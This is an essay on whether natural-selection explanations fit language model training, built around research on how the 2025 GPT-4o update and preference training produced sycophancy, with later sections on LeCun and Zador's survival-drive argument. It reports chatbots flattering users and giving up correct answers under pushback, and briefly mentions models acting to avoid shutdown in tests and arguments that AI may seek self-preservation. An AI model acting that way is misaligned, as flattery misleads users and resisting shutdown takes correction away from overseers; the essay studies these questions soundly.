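# Explaining language model behaviour by analogy to evolutionary adaptation

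## What a selection explanation is and how a language model is trained

Biologists explain many traits of living things by natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells Darwin's example of wolves, which have long legs because longer-legged wolves caught more prey, starved less often and left more offspring with legs like theirs. This is a selection explanation, which accounts for the existence of a trait by citing the past effects that made the trait persist or spread. Some researchers and philosophers want to explain the behaviour of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in the same way. The models have stable habits that nobody wrote into them by hand. But they learned from text, have no bodies and never had to survive or reproduce, so it is an open question whether this form of explanation applies to them.

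### Three explanations of flattery

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made the chatbot noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Researchers call this eagerness to please sycophancy, and there are at least three ways to explain where it comes from.

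One explanation of a chatbot's sycophancy is selection, meaning that people rewarded flattery and so training kept it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a similar account of one update. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with the update's other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the general mechanism. If the people who compare replies tend to prefer the one that matches the user's premise, a second network trained to predict their choices can learn to score agreement highly. Training a chatbot to score well with that network then makes it more likely to agree, even when the premise is false.

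Raters prefer flattery less strongly than this story suggests. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded the replies in three public collections of human ratings. In the collection with the largest effect, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. In the collection with the smallest effect, the two figures were almost equal. The preference was often strongest where the user was right and agreement is harmless. On moral claims that the graders judged invalid, raters in one collection leaned heavily towards the agreeable reply, while raters in another leaned slightly against it. Some data therefore contains a reward for flattery, but a selection explanation has to cite the ratings that the particular model was trained on.

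Another explanation is inheritance from data. Human writing contains plenty of deference and flattery, and a model that learns to predict it will pick them up. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 published snapshots of models from five families, taken before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. They placed a claim about the answer before a multiple-choice question and measured how far it shifted the model's probabilities. Before any chatbot training, every model shifted towards the claimed answer, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger described as nearly always wrong. Chatbot training mostly preserved this ranking of sources. But when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the text predictors largely kept a correct answer,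 while every chatbot version gave it up more often than its predecessor had. "Sycophancy" therefore covers at least two traits, and inheritance from text explains shifting towards a claimed answer much better than it explains giving up a correct answer when challenged.

The last explanation is that developers trained models to be agreeable, which is useful in an assistant, and flattery came along as a by-product. OpenAI hints at this in its first post on the GPT-4o case, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it writes that attempting to be useful or supportive "can have unintended side effects". An experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), reported in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, supports this explanation. They rewrote the replies in 1,617 conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content, and trained five models on the result without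 rewarding agreement with falsehoods. The warm models' error rates were about 7 percentage points higher than the originals' overall, and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief. The team also trained two models on coldly worded versions of the same conversations, and these showed no comparable decline.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, followed an open model, OLMo 3, through a training stage that uses pairs of replies, one marked as better. The share of correct answers that the model dropped under pressure rose from 12% to 32%, although the pairs contained no overt examples of caving in. In half of the data, a large model had written the replies marked as better and a small model the others, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely to cave. Training only on pairs from these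 two models gave a share of 35%, while swapping the labels gave 0.6%. Blank and colleagues argue that learning to be agreeable in general does not explain the rise either, so OLMo 3 seems to have picked up the caving along with other traits that distinguish the large model from the small one. The size of the effect depends on the test. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested OLMo 3 with other questions and a series of escalating rebuttals, and found only a small rise at this stage, from 60.5% to 63.8%.

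### How a trait works and why it exists

These explanations address how a chatbot came to flatter people, not what goes on inside it while it does so. The biologist Ernst Mayr drew this distinction in 1961 using the example of bird migration, as Scientific American's *The New Meanings of How and Why in Biology?* recounts. One can ask how a bird's brain orients and navigates, or how birds came to migrate at all. Mayr called the answer to the first question a proximate cause and the answer to the second an ultimate cause. He held that the two answer separate questions and do not compete, according to *Cause and effect in biology revisited*, a later assessment of his argument.

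Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, objects that Mayr's terms "proximate" and "ultimate" have come to conflate two distinctions, one between immediate and historical causes and the other between mechanism and adaptive function. Selection is only one kind of historical explanation. If a model flatters because its training text contained flattery, that explanation is historical, but it assigns flattery no function in the model.

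Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, argues for the same distinction in her own field. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she imagines a researcher who finds a unit in a network that becomes active before French text, and who sees that turning the unit up makes the model produce more French. The researcher has learned something about how the model works, but not why it works that way.

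When does a history count as selection? The most cited answer comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, set out three conditions, which he later reworded. In substance they are:

1. *Variation.* Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. *Differences in fitness.* Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
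3. *Heredity.* Offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals.

The 1970 wording required fitness itself to be heritable. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, shows that this is too strict. If tall individuals have more offspring in one generation and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects the number of offspring by then. In biology, fitness means relative success in leaving descendants. In the analogy with language models, it means relative success on the training objective, the quantity that training improves.

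An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that selection requires the trait to cause the unequal reproduction. If a flood happens to drown mostly short-legged wolves, the average leg gets longer by chance. Likewise, a selection explanation of flattery requires that users clicked thumbs-up because a reply flattered them, not because the flattering replies were also better written. Godfrey-Smith does not, however, require variation to be random, and he sees no theoretically important line between natural and artificial selection, so the involvement of human designers does not by itself rule selection out.

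Only some traits of an evolved creature exist because selection favoured them. An *adaptation* is a trait that exists because earlier versions of it improved the score on which selection acted. The classic example is the vertebrate eye, which developed from a light-sensitive patch through many rounds of selection for slightly better sight. A *by-product* was not itself selected but accompanied something that was. Blood is red because haemoglobin is red, and haemoglobin was selected for carrying oxygen, not for its colour. (Biologists also call a by-product a "spandrel", after the leftover spaces between arches.) A *vestige* is a structure that persists after it has stopped being useful. For example, some cave fish begin to grow eyes as embryos, though the adults live in permanent darkness and have none.

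Saphra suspects that networks contain vestiges too. In networks that classify images, some units respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. Performance improves when researchers stop these units from forming during training, which is good evidence that the units are not needed, even though they look indispensable. To call them vestiges, one would also have to show that they were useful earlier in training. The result also concerns image classifiers, not language models.

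### What training does

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. To write a reply, a program draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The function is a neural network, a large set of simple connected units, and each connection has a *weight*, a number that sets its strength. Yao and colleagues mainly studied small models, with seven or eight billion weights. The weights start out random, and what a model learns in training is stored in them.

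*Pretraining* is the first and longest stage. The training program takes passages from a very large collection of text and checks, at each position, the probability $p$ that the model gave to the token that came next. The error at that position is $-\ln p$. Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.20. The error is about 1.61. It would be about 1.56 at a probability of 0.21, and zero at a probability of 1.

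*Gradient descent* is the procedure that lowers the error. For each weight $w$ it calculates how the average error $E$ over a small batch of text would change if that weight rose very slightly, and then moves the weight a little way in the opposite direction:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. Each step changes all the weights at once. The program then fetches another batch and takes another step, repeating this cycle an enormous number of times. It uses calculus to find the direction of each step rather than trying random changes. The result is a base model, which continues almost any text plausibly but does not yet converse well.

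In *post-training*, developers first continue training the model on example prompts with good replies, using the same prediction error as before. They then train it on judgements of which replies are better. In OpenAI's description of reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to a prompt, the replies are rated using reward signals, and the weights are updated to make the higher-rated replies more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. A common alternative trains the model directly on pairs of replies in which one is marked as better, without a separate rating step. Blank and colleagues studied this stage. Many developers also train the model on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems.

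The change of objective affects when training favours flattery. In pretraining, a flattering continuation lowers the error exactly where a human author flattered somebody. In reinforcement learning, a flattering reply is reinforced only if it scores well, whether or not any human ever wrote such a thing. But gradient descent adjusts the model in both stages, and even in pretraining the model came to copy human flattery because copying it improved a score. Inheritance from data is therefore harder to separate from selection by training than it first appears.

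### What is missing, and what is in dispute

A wolf must feed and protect its body, and it eventually dies, leaving pups if things go well. A training run has no obvious counterpart to any of this. Gradient descent alters a single set of weights in place. A large error leads to a larger correction rather than a death, and no step produces offspring that inherit from a parent and compete with siblings. Some textbook versions of the conditions for natural selection list reproduction as a separate requirement. Godfrey-Smith largely agrees that deaths without births, as when a disease thins out a population before any of its members breed, are only part of natural selection, and an ordinary training run lacks even that part.

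To apply Lewontin's conditions, one must therefore say what the population is. It might consist of alternative settings of the weights, if gradient descent is mathematically linked to selection, or of whole models, which developers actually copy, modify and abandon.

Whether selection can explain a model's behaviour is a separate question from whether training produces internal structures like those that evolution produced, or only similar outputs. An internal structure here means a pattern in a network's weights or activations that researchers can identify and alter, and whose effect on output they can measure. Sycophancy has at least one. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found that directions in OLMo 3's activations that correspond to traits of this kind form within the first 0.22% of pretraining and can still steer the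 finished chatbot. Flattery is therefore more than a surface pattern in the output, but this finding doesn't show whether the structure resembles anything in a person who flatters to win approval. Selection might have produced flattery through a mechanism quite unlike a human one, or learning from human text might have rebuilt a human-like mechanism that training never selected for its own sake.

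On the origin of the behaviour, the main positions are these:

- Training is itself a form of selection, and gradient descent does for weights what differences in reproduction do for genes.
- Selection acts on populations of whole AI systems in a competitive market and will tend to make them selfish, a view that Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, attribute to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks.
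- Such selection is real only in a minimal sense and resembles domestication, in which people choose the traits, as Boudry and Friederich themselves hold.
- Models take adaptive behaviour over from human writing, so that the selection which explains it acted on people.
- AI systems have no reason to develop human-like drives for dominance, because natural selection did not make them, as Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued in 2019.
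- Advanced systems will tend to protect themselves without any history of selection, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal, as Steve Omohundro argued in 2008.

There are two views about a network's internal structure. One is that a network can predict human text well enough only if it builds something like the processes that produced the text. The other is that a network can match the behaviour without any of the internal causes that produce it in people.

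## The case that gradient descent is a form of natural selection

Training a neural network differs from human learning in several ways. A language model needs far more text than any child hears, its weights stop changing once training ends, and training it on a new skill can wreck an old one. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, suggests that gradient descent is better compared to human evolution, which slowly encoded the experience of countless ancestors in DNA. On this view, the counterpart of human learning is in-context learning, in which a trained model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed.

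Buckman offers this as an analogy and notes where it fits badly. For instance, large models have more weights than the human genome would suggest, and a model at the start of a conversation can do much more than a newborn. But he claims in a footnote that, under a handful of assumptions, the limiting behaviour of evolution is gradient descent.

*The Darwinian mind of the machine* (van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, 2026) calls language models "Darwinian creatures", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for organisms whose behaviour natural selection fixed before birth. In this account, the population is the space of all possible weight settings, each gradient step is a small mutation, the environment is a fixed archive of human text, and selection pressure comes from prediction error. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro are linguists interested in how children acquire language. Some researchers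 argue that since language models mastered grammar without any inborn knowledge of it, children can too. If training is closer to evolution than to childhood, that argument fails, because training stands in for whatever evolution gave the child.

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro acknowledge that talk of models "surviving" is their own metaphor. A bigger difficulty is that gradient descent is hard to fit to their definition of evolution as blind variation and environmental selection acting on populations across generations. Only one of the possible weight settings exists at any moment of training, and gradient descent calculates each step instead of varying the weights blindly. So the informal case needs mathematics to show that the resemblance is more than verbal.

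### The Price equation

The usual starting point is an equation that George Price published in 1970. Suppose that a population contains several types, numbered $i$. Type $i$ makes up a fraction $q_i$ of the population and has the trait value $\theta_i$, such as a leg length. A generation later the fractions are $q_i'$ and the trait values are $\theta_i'$. The average trait has changed by

$$\Delta\bar\theta = \sum_i q_i'\theta_i' - \sum_i q_i\theta_i .$$

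Adding and subtracting $\sum_i q_i'\theta_i$ splits this into two parts:

$$\Delta\bar\theta = \sum_i (q_i' - q_i)\,\theta_i + \sum_i q_i'\,(\theta_i' - \theta_i).$$

Now let $w_i$ be the relative fitness of type $i$, the factor by which its share grows or shrinks, so that $q_i' = w_i q_i$. (The last section used $w$ for a network's weight. From here on $w$ is fitness, and $\theta$ is a trait or a weight.) The shares always add up to 1, so average fitness is 1 as well, and the first sum is then the covariance of fitness and trait. The second sum is an average of the changes $\Delta\theta_i = \theta_i' - \theta_i$, weighted by fitness. This gives the Price equation:

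$$\Delta\bar\theta = \mathrm{Cov}(w,\theta) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta\theta).$$

The covariance is positive when types with more of the trait also leave more offspring. The second term covers differences between offspring and their parents.

Suppose a population has trait values of 1, 2 and 3 at frequencies of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, with relative fitnesses of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The average trait value is 2. After selection, the frequencies are 1/8, 1/2 and 3/8, and the average is 2.25. If offspring match their parents exactly, the second term is zero and the covariance accounts for the whole change of 0.25. If every offspring's trait value were 0.1 lower than its parent's, perhaps because food was scarce, the second term would be −0.1 and the average would rise by only 0.15.

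The link to gradient descent comes from rewriting the covariance as the variance of the trait times the slope of a straight line fitted to fitness against the trait. In the example, each extra unit of the trait adds 0.5 to fitness, so the slope is 0.5. The variance is also 0.5, and the product is again 0.25.

Now take a network with a single weight $\theta$, and define its performance as the negative of its error, so that reducing error improves performance. If performance rises by 0.5 per unit of $\theta$ and the learning rate is 0.5, a gradient step moves $\theta$ by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, as far as selection moved the population's average. The distances match because the example sets the learning rate equal to the variance. Even when these two values differ, both rules multiply a slope by a number that scales the step.

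### Lande's equation and Frank's law

For several traits at once, biologists use an equation that Russell Lande developed in the 1970s:

$$\Delta\bar z = G\,\nabla \ln \bar W .$$

Here $\bar z$ is the list of average traits, $\bar W$ is the population's mean fitness, and $\nabla \ln \bar W$ lists how steeply the logarithm of mean fitness rises with each trait. $G$ is a table of the traits' genetic variances and covariances. Suppose two traits each have a variance of 0.5 and a covariance of 0.3, and selection favours only the first, with a slope of 0.5. The first trait rises by 0.25. The second rises by 0.15 as a by-product, although it does not affect fitness.

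Plain gradient descent has no such covariances between weights, because it multiplies every weight's slope by the same learning rate, but it does have them between behaviours. Let $J$ be a table of how strongly each behaviour responds to a small change in each weight. If performance depends on the weights only through these behaviours, a small gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the behaviours by $\eta JJ^{\mathsf T}$ times the slope of performance, so this matrix takes the place of $G$. Two behaviours that depend on many of the same weights, in the same direction, will rise together even if training rewards only one. This could be why the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to sound warm also made more errors, though nobody has measured $J$ in that case.

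The evolutionary biologist Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the Price equation into a general rule for how parameters change:

$$\Delta\theta = Mf + b + \xi .$$

- $f$, the *force*, is usually the slope of performance. In a population it is the slope of a line fitted across the individuals present. In a network it is the gradient at a single point.
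- $M$, the *metric*, converts the slope into a distance. In a population it is the table of variances and covariances. In plain gradient descent it is the learning rate. In Newton's method, an older optimisation technique, it is the inverse of the surface's curvature, so that steps are short where the slope changes quickly.
- $b$, the *bias*, covers changes that do not come from shifting frequencies, like the offspring's shorter legs in the example. In training, its main counterpart is momentum, which carries each step partly in the direction of earlier ones.
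- $\xi$ is *noise* that averages zero.

Frank gets from a population to a single network by letting the individuals cluster ever closer around their average. The fitted slope then becomes the gradient at that point. The variance shrinks towards zero, so another quantity has to serve as $M$. Frank argues that this substitution is valid because the four terms completely determine the change in the parameters, whether or not a population produced it.

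### Stronger results

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) tries to go beyond a likeness of form by deriving gradient descent from blind trial and error. The proof needs only one network, not a population. Each mutation adds a small random number to every weight. If the error falls or stays the same, the mutation is kept. If the error rises by an amount $\Delta$, the mutation is kept with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta}$, where $\beta$ sets how strict the test is. Random mutations raise the error as often as they lower it, but the test rejects some of those that raise it, so the weights drift towards lower error. For very small mutations with variance $\sigma^2$, the average drift matches gradient descent with a learning rate of $\beta\sigma^2/2$.

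The match holds for the average of many runs, but a single run is much noisier. If the error has a slope of 1, $\sigma$ is 0.01 and $\beta$ is 10, each trial moves the weight downhill by 0.0005 on average, while a typical mutation is 20 times as large. After about 400 trials, the total downhill movement is as large as the random wandering. If the test is so strict that it rejects every harmful mutation, the average step still points down the gradient, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

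The acceptance rule comes from the physics of particles, where $\beta$ is an inverse temperature, but the result doesn't depend on that rule. Suppose instead that a cell divides into two mutated daughters and only one survives, with better odds for the fitter one. If the mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction, the survivor's average displacement still points up the fitness slope.

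Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, use a model from population genetics instead. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a random batch of data.) They assume that each organism carries one copy of its genes, that selection is strong and that mutations are rare, so each mutation has time to spread according to its own fitness before another interferes. Their algorithm tries $N$ random changes of limited size to the weights and keeps the best. They prove that if the error surface is smooth and not flat, the best change converges on the step that gradient descent would take on the same batch as $N$ grows without limit and the steps shrink.

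An unlimited $N$ is a strong assumption. With two weights, a random direction has a one in four chance of lying within 45 degrees of the gradient. By the formula that Kucharavy and colleagues give, the chance with 100 weights is below one in ten thousand trillion, and language models have billions of weights. However, a mutation can help without being that close to the gradient, and they regard an infinite population as unnecessary in practice. Their experiments used networks that recognise handwritten digits. They also note that the match with biology is strict only when adaptation starts from a code that already works well. This condition fits post-training better than the start of pretraining, when the weights are random.

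The philosopher Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects to explaining evolution with a temperature, and derives gradient steps from a large population that reproduces asexually. In each generation, individuals multiply according to their fitness and then mutate at random, with variance $\mu^2$. The average of a small cluster of similar individuals moves by the cluster's variance $\sigma^2$ times the slope of the logarithm of fitness, so $\sigma^2$ acts as the learning rate.

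The logarithm suits pretraining because the prediction error is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the correct next word. If log-fitness is the error with its sign reversed, fitness is $p$. A hypothetical network that gave the correct word, "Paris", a probability of 0.20 would have a one in five chance of surviving that word.

Mutation keeps widening the cluster, and the derivation holds only while the cluster is narrow. Grimmer therefore selects a smaller cluster at random from within it and follows that one instead. The random choice shifts the average, and this shift is genetic drift. Between generation $g$ and the next, the variance of the shift must be

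$$\text{drift}_g = \mu^2 - (\sigma^2_{g+1} - \sigma^2_g).$$

Suppose $\mu^2$ is 0.01. With a constant learning rate, the drift has a variance of 0.01. If the learning rate falls from 0.50 to 0.48, the variance rises to 0.03. A rise from 0.50 to 0.52 is impossible, because the variance would have to be negative. Ordinary gradient descent includes no such drift, and its random batches don't supply it, because Grimmer treats them as changes in the environment from one generation to the next. Without mutation and at a constant learning rate, the formula requires no drift, but developers usually vary the learning rate during training.

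The popular optimiser Adam needs larger changes. It scales each weight's step according to the size of past gradients and adds momentum. Momentum can keep the weights moving where performance is flat, whereas only drift can move an evolving population when there are no differences in fitness. Grimmer therefore replaces momentum with extra variance in the direction of past gradients, which strengthens selection only where there is a slope. The scaling must also exclude the current gradient, because a cluster's variance cannot depend on a slope that selection has yet to act on. The altered Adam still climbed a narrow curved ridge in a standard two-dimensional test.

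Grimmer wants to give biologists faster simulations of evolution, and the derivation supports that aim. By the same derivation, however, developers are not simulating natural selection when they train language models, because they run Adam and similar methods with ordinary momentum and without the required drift.

All of these results also simplify biology by leaving out sexual recombination and assuming that a genotype's fitness does not depend on the rest of the population. Pretraining on a fixed archive of text meets the second assumption better than most ecosystems do. Grimmer answers the objection that real genes are discrete by pointing out that the mathematics of inherited traits has always treated those traits as continuous.

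### Replies as a population

Reinforcement learning comes closer to selection in a real population. One can treat a model's possible replies to a prompt as types and their probabilities as frequencies. Training then raises the frequency of replies that score well.

The correspondence is exact in one common setting, where developers train a model on reward but penalise it for moving away from the starting model. In the model that best balances reward against this penalty, each reply's probability is its old probability multiplied by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Here $r$ is the reply's reward and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. One round of selection with $e^{r/\tau}$ as fitness makes the same change. Suppose flattering replies start with a probability of 20% and have 1.5 times the fitness of plain ones. One round raises their probability to 27%,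 and ten rounds in a row would raise it to 94%.

Training only approaches this optimum, and it may take a different path. Suppose a model computes the probabilities of two replies from a separate adjustable score for each. In a population, the share $p$ of the better reply grows at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)$. Under an ordinary gradient step on the scores, the rate is proportional to $p^2(1-p)^2$. In the population, the share therefore grows about 25 times more slowly at 1% than at 50%, while under gradient descent it grows about 640 times more slowly. In Frank's terms, the two processes have the same force but different metrics, and a modified step called the natural gradient restores the population's rule.

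Kucharavy and colleagues credit Salimans and colleagues, who worked on evolutionary search in 2017, with the informal observation that standard reinforcement learning tries out different actions (for a language model, different replies), while evolutionary search tries out different weights. Both methods produce variants before scoring them, and the higher-scoring ones gain influence over what comes next. Pretraining works differently, because the training text supplies the right token and the model doesn't have to try alternatives. If raters rewarded flattery, "selection" is therefore a more literal description of how a chatbot came to flatter its users than of how the base model learned to predict flattering text.

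### Objections and replies

The Price equation follows from the definition of an average, so it holds for any population that changes, whatever the cause. In the flood that drowned mostly short-legged wolves, leg length covaries with survival, so the change falls under the first term just as it would if long legs had helped the wolves to hunt. Frank accepts that his law is only a way of dividing change into parts, but values it for the connections it reveals. The law also covers Newton's method and Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, so fitting it cannot be enough to make a process natural selection. Grimmer makes the related complaint that the law sorts the parts of an algorithm without showing which evolutionary process could produce them.

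The defenders have a better reply to the flood example. A gradient measures how the error would change if one weight moved slightly and the others stayed fixed. This is a causal quantity, whereas a covariance between leg length and survival may be an accident. The training text can still contain accidental correlations; flattery, for instance, might appear alongside something else the model needs to predict. But the weight's effect on the error is still causal, so in that respect gradient descent meets the causal requirement on selection more directly than selection in many natural populations does.

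The lack of a population is a harder objection to answer. If a single network counts as a population of one, its relative fitness is 1 by definition and its variance is zero, so the covariance term in the Price equation is also zero. The whole gradient step then falls under the second term, as does the shortening of legs by scarce food. Grimmer's own framework leads to the same conclusion, because selection can't act on a lineage without variance.

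One reply is that the population can be hypothetical. Grimmer describes the clusters as bookkeeping, and Frank's account requires only the four terms. A hypothetical population is enough to predict how the weights will change, but it explains their history less well, since a selection explanation of the wolf's legs refers to shorter-legged wolves that really lived and starved. Whitelam and colleagues can say that a population is unnecessary, but their procedure compares a network with a mutated copy at every trial, and gradient descent never makes such a copy.

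A third difference is that gradient steps are directed toward lower loss, while mutations arise whether or not they help. Buckman replies that calculating the gradient is just a far more efficient way to get the update that natural selection would reach by trial and error. Godfrey-Smith's account of selection allows this reply because it does not require variation to be random. Anyone who adopts van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro's definition cannot use the reply, because that definition requires variation to be blind.

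Gradient descent and evolution may differ in their noise even where their average paths agree. Suppose two weights matter only for French text. A batch with an unusual amount of French will tend to change both together, in a way that depends on the data, while independent mutations change each one at random. Whether this difference affects the finished model is an open question. Kucharavy and colleagues cite evidence that noise from small batches helps networks generalise, but that its exact distribution matters little. They also cite evidence that large steps are important for generalisation, whereas the proofs of equivalence assume very small steps.

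Gradient descent is therefore natural selection only in a weaker sense than the one that applies to wolves. It keeps and strengthens what has already improved a score, but it has no competing individuals that leave different numbers of offspring. The weaker sense is enough for a trained network to have adaptations as the last section defined them. It is also compatible with calling training a form of learning or comparing it to the development of a single organism.

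### From the equation to particular behaviours

The shared mathematics gives reason to expect that, in general, a behaviour that affects neither error nor reward will not spread on its own account, though it may spread by chance or because it shares weights with one that affects either. How fast a behaviour spreads should depend on both the metric and the reward, so a rare habit may stay rare for a long time even when raters would like it. These claims can be wrong in a given case, and researchers can check them by measuring gradients and following a behaviour through training.

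Explaining a particular behaviour requires facts that the equation does not contain. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro use an example from Dutch, where speakers shorten *dat is* ("that is") to *das* in some sentences but never in *ik weet wat dat is* ("I know what that is"). They argue that training eliminates weight settings that break this rule because those settings predict Dutch text badly. Strictly, training corrects a single setting rather than eliminating any, but the explanation still holds because it relies on the fact that people don't use the short form there when they write Dutch.

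Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro also propose a test. If they are right, a trained model should learn an unfamiliar human language from relatively little data but struggle with an invented language that breaks the principles common to all human languages. This result would be evidence that the model contains something like an inborn grammar. It would not show that selection put the grammar there, since any procedure that fits a network closely to human languages might produce the same result.

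Similarly, the covariance between flattery and reward depends on the raters. It is positive where they prefer flattering replies and negative where they dislike them, so we can't derive its sign in a given chatbot's training from theorems about gradient descent.

Hunger, injury and rivals made traits such as fear of death or a wish to dominate useful to animals, so natural selection favoured them. For a language model, the training text and the reward signal determine which traits gradient descent favours. An argument that training produced a fear of death would have to identify the passages or rewards that made the fear, or something linked to it, improve the model's score.

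## Whether adaptation needs a body or something to survive

Because natural selection did not make AI systems, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun expect them to have no survival instinct or urge to dominate people. Some philosophers hold, more generally, that nothing inside a system can be *for* anything unless the system has to keep itself going.

### LeCun and Zador's argument

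LeCun and Zador made their case in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It does not supply the goal.
2. Animals got the goals of surviving and propagating from natural selection, which built them into even simple nervous systems as instincts.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.
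4. Their intelligence can therefore serve whatever goals people set, and they will not try to take over of their own accord.

LeCun and Zador compare species to argue that intelligence does not bring a drive for dominance. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight over mates. The comparison suggests that an animal can be intelligent without seeking dominance. It gives less support to the idea that intelligence can exist without a drive to survive, because all these animals try to stay alive.

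The inference from "no selection for survival" to "no survival drive" is weak. If selection never favoured survival in AI systems, a survival drive in one of them would not be an adaptation for survival, but it might still exist as a by-product, like the redness of blood.

LeCun and Zador could reply that complicated traits rarely arise by accident, and that a survival instinct is complicated because an animal has to detect a danger, rank it above other concerns and respond in time. But a model might copy such a drive from human writing, or protect itself because staying in operation helps it reach some other goal. Some models have acted to avoid shutdown in tests. People also don't fully control which goals training instils, as when OpenAI unintentionally made GPT-4o flatter its users.

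Even if the argument worked, it would rule out only one kind of adaptation, a survival instinct. A model could still have traits that exist because they improved its score in training. Ruling those out too would require a theory in which a trait's function depends on survival.

### Functions as self-maintenance

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. Philosophers want a theory of function to explain both why the heart exists and why a heart that pumps badly is failing at something. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, derive both from how living things maintain themselves.

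Their simplest example of self-maintenance is a candle flame. The flame keeps the temperature high enough for combustion, vaporises wax and draws in oxygen, so burning sustains the conditions for more burning. A flame has no parts with functions, however, because all its ingredients contribute to the same single pattern. In a cell, the membrane holds chemicals at workable concentrations, while DNA serves as a template for proteins, which decay and need constant replacement. Mossio and colleagues therefore give a part a function only if it meets three conditions:

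- The part helps to maintain the organisation of the system.
- That organisation in turn helps to produce and maintain the part.
- The system generates several distinct structures, which contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The heart meets all three conditions. Suppose a language model has a *circuit*, a group of connected units that together do one job, and that this circuit's job is to make a chatbot agree with the user. In a finished model, the circuit fails the first condition because the weights stay on a disk whatever it does, and a flattering reply does not repair them. It fails the second because a training program produced it and the network does not renew it. The network contains distinct structures, but they don't help maintain it either.

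The analogy is closer during training. If agreeing with the user lowers the error or raises the reward, that helps explain why the circuit that produces the agreement is still there thousands of steps later. Many training programs also shrink every weight slightly at each step, so a circuit that no longer improves the score gradually fades. This resembles the flame, in that an effect sustains its own cause. But the loop depends on a program, an archive of text and a building full of computers, none of which the network maintains.

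One could also count the company that runs the model as part of the system. If flattery pleases customers, and their payments keep the computers running, the circuit helps to maintain the company, which in turn maintains the circuit. The circuit might then have a function in the company, though still not in the model alone. Mossio and colleagues expect their theory to extend to artefacts, but leave that case for later work.

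Organisational theories also have trouble with malfunction. A heart that has stopped pumping no longer helps to maintain anything, so it seems to have lost the very function it is failing to perform. According to Barandiaran, the most influential reply is that a malfunctioning part still meets the basic conditions for having a function but violates a second set of norms, which concern regulation. He finds this needlessly complicated, and too narrow to cover some standard cases of malfunction. He proposes a different organisational theory rather than abandoning the approach.

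### The enactive objection to language models

Enactive theories of mind hold that thought and purpose grow out of the activity that keeps a living thing alive. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies this view to models like ChatGPT. In its account, an agent must produce or sustain itself as an individual, its own need to continue must determine what is good or bad for it, and it must be the source of its interactions with its surroundings.

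A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all these requirements. Its metabolism makes its parts and its membrane, so sugar is good for it and a poison that dissolves the membrane is bad, and it changes course accordingly. ChatGPT, by contrast, depends on people and their equipment to exist. It doesn't risk falling apart if it acts wrongly, and the error that training reduces is "completely extrinsic to the operations of the system". Barandiaran and Almendros grant that training on texts full of human purposes gives ChatGPT's output a purposeful structure, but they deny that the purposes are ChatGPT's own.

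They do not claim that agency requires a biological body. They argue that in people, a network of habits that sustains itself through action can support agency beyond biological survival. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) goes further. It starts from the enactive conditions set out by the researchers Birhane and McGann: a body, participation in a shared activity, and precariousness (a continued existence that depends on what happens to it). It accepts even a simulated body, provided that the body's state carries over from one encounter to the next and that the results of a conversation change what it can do later. So the objection applies to present language models but need not apply to every possible machine.

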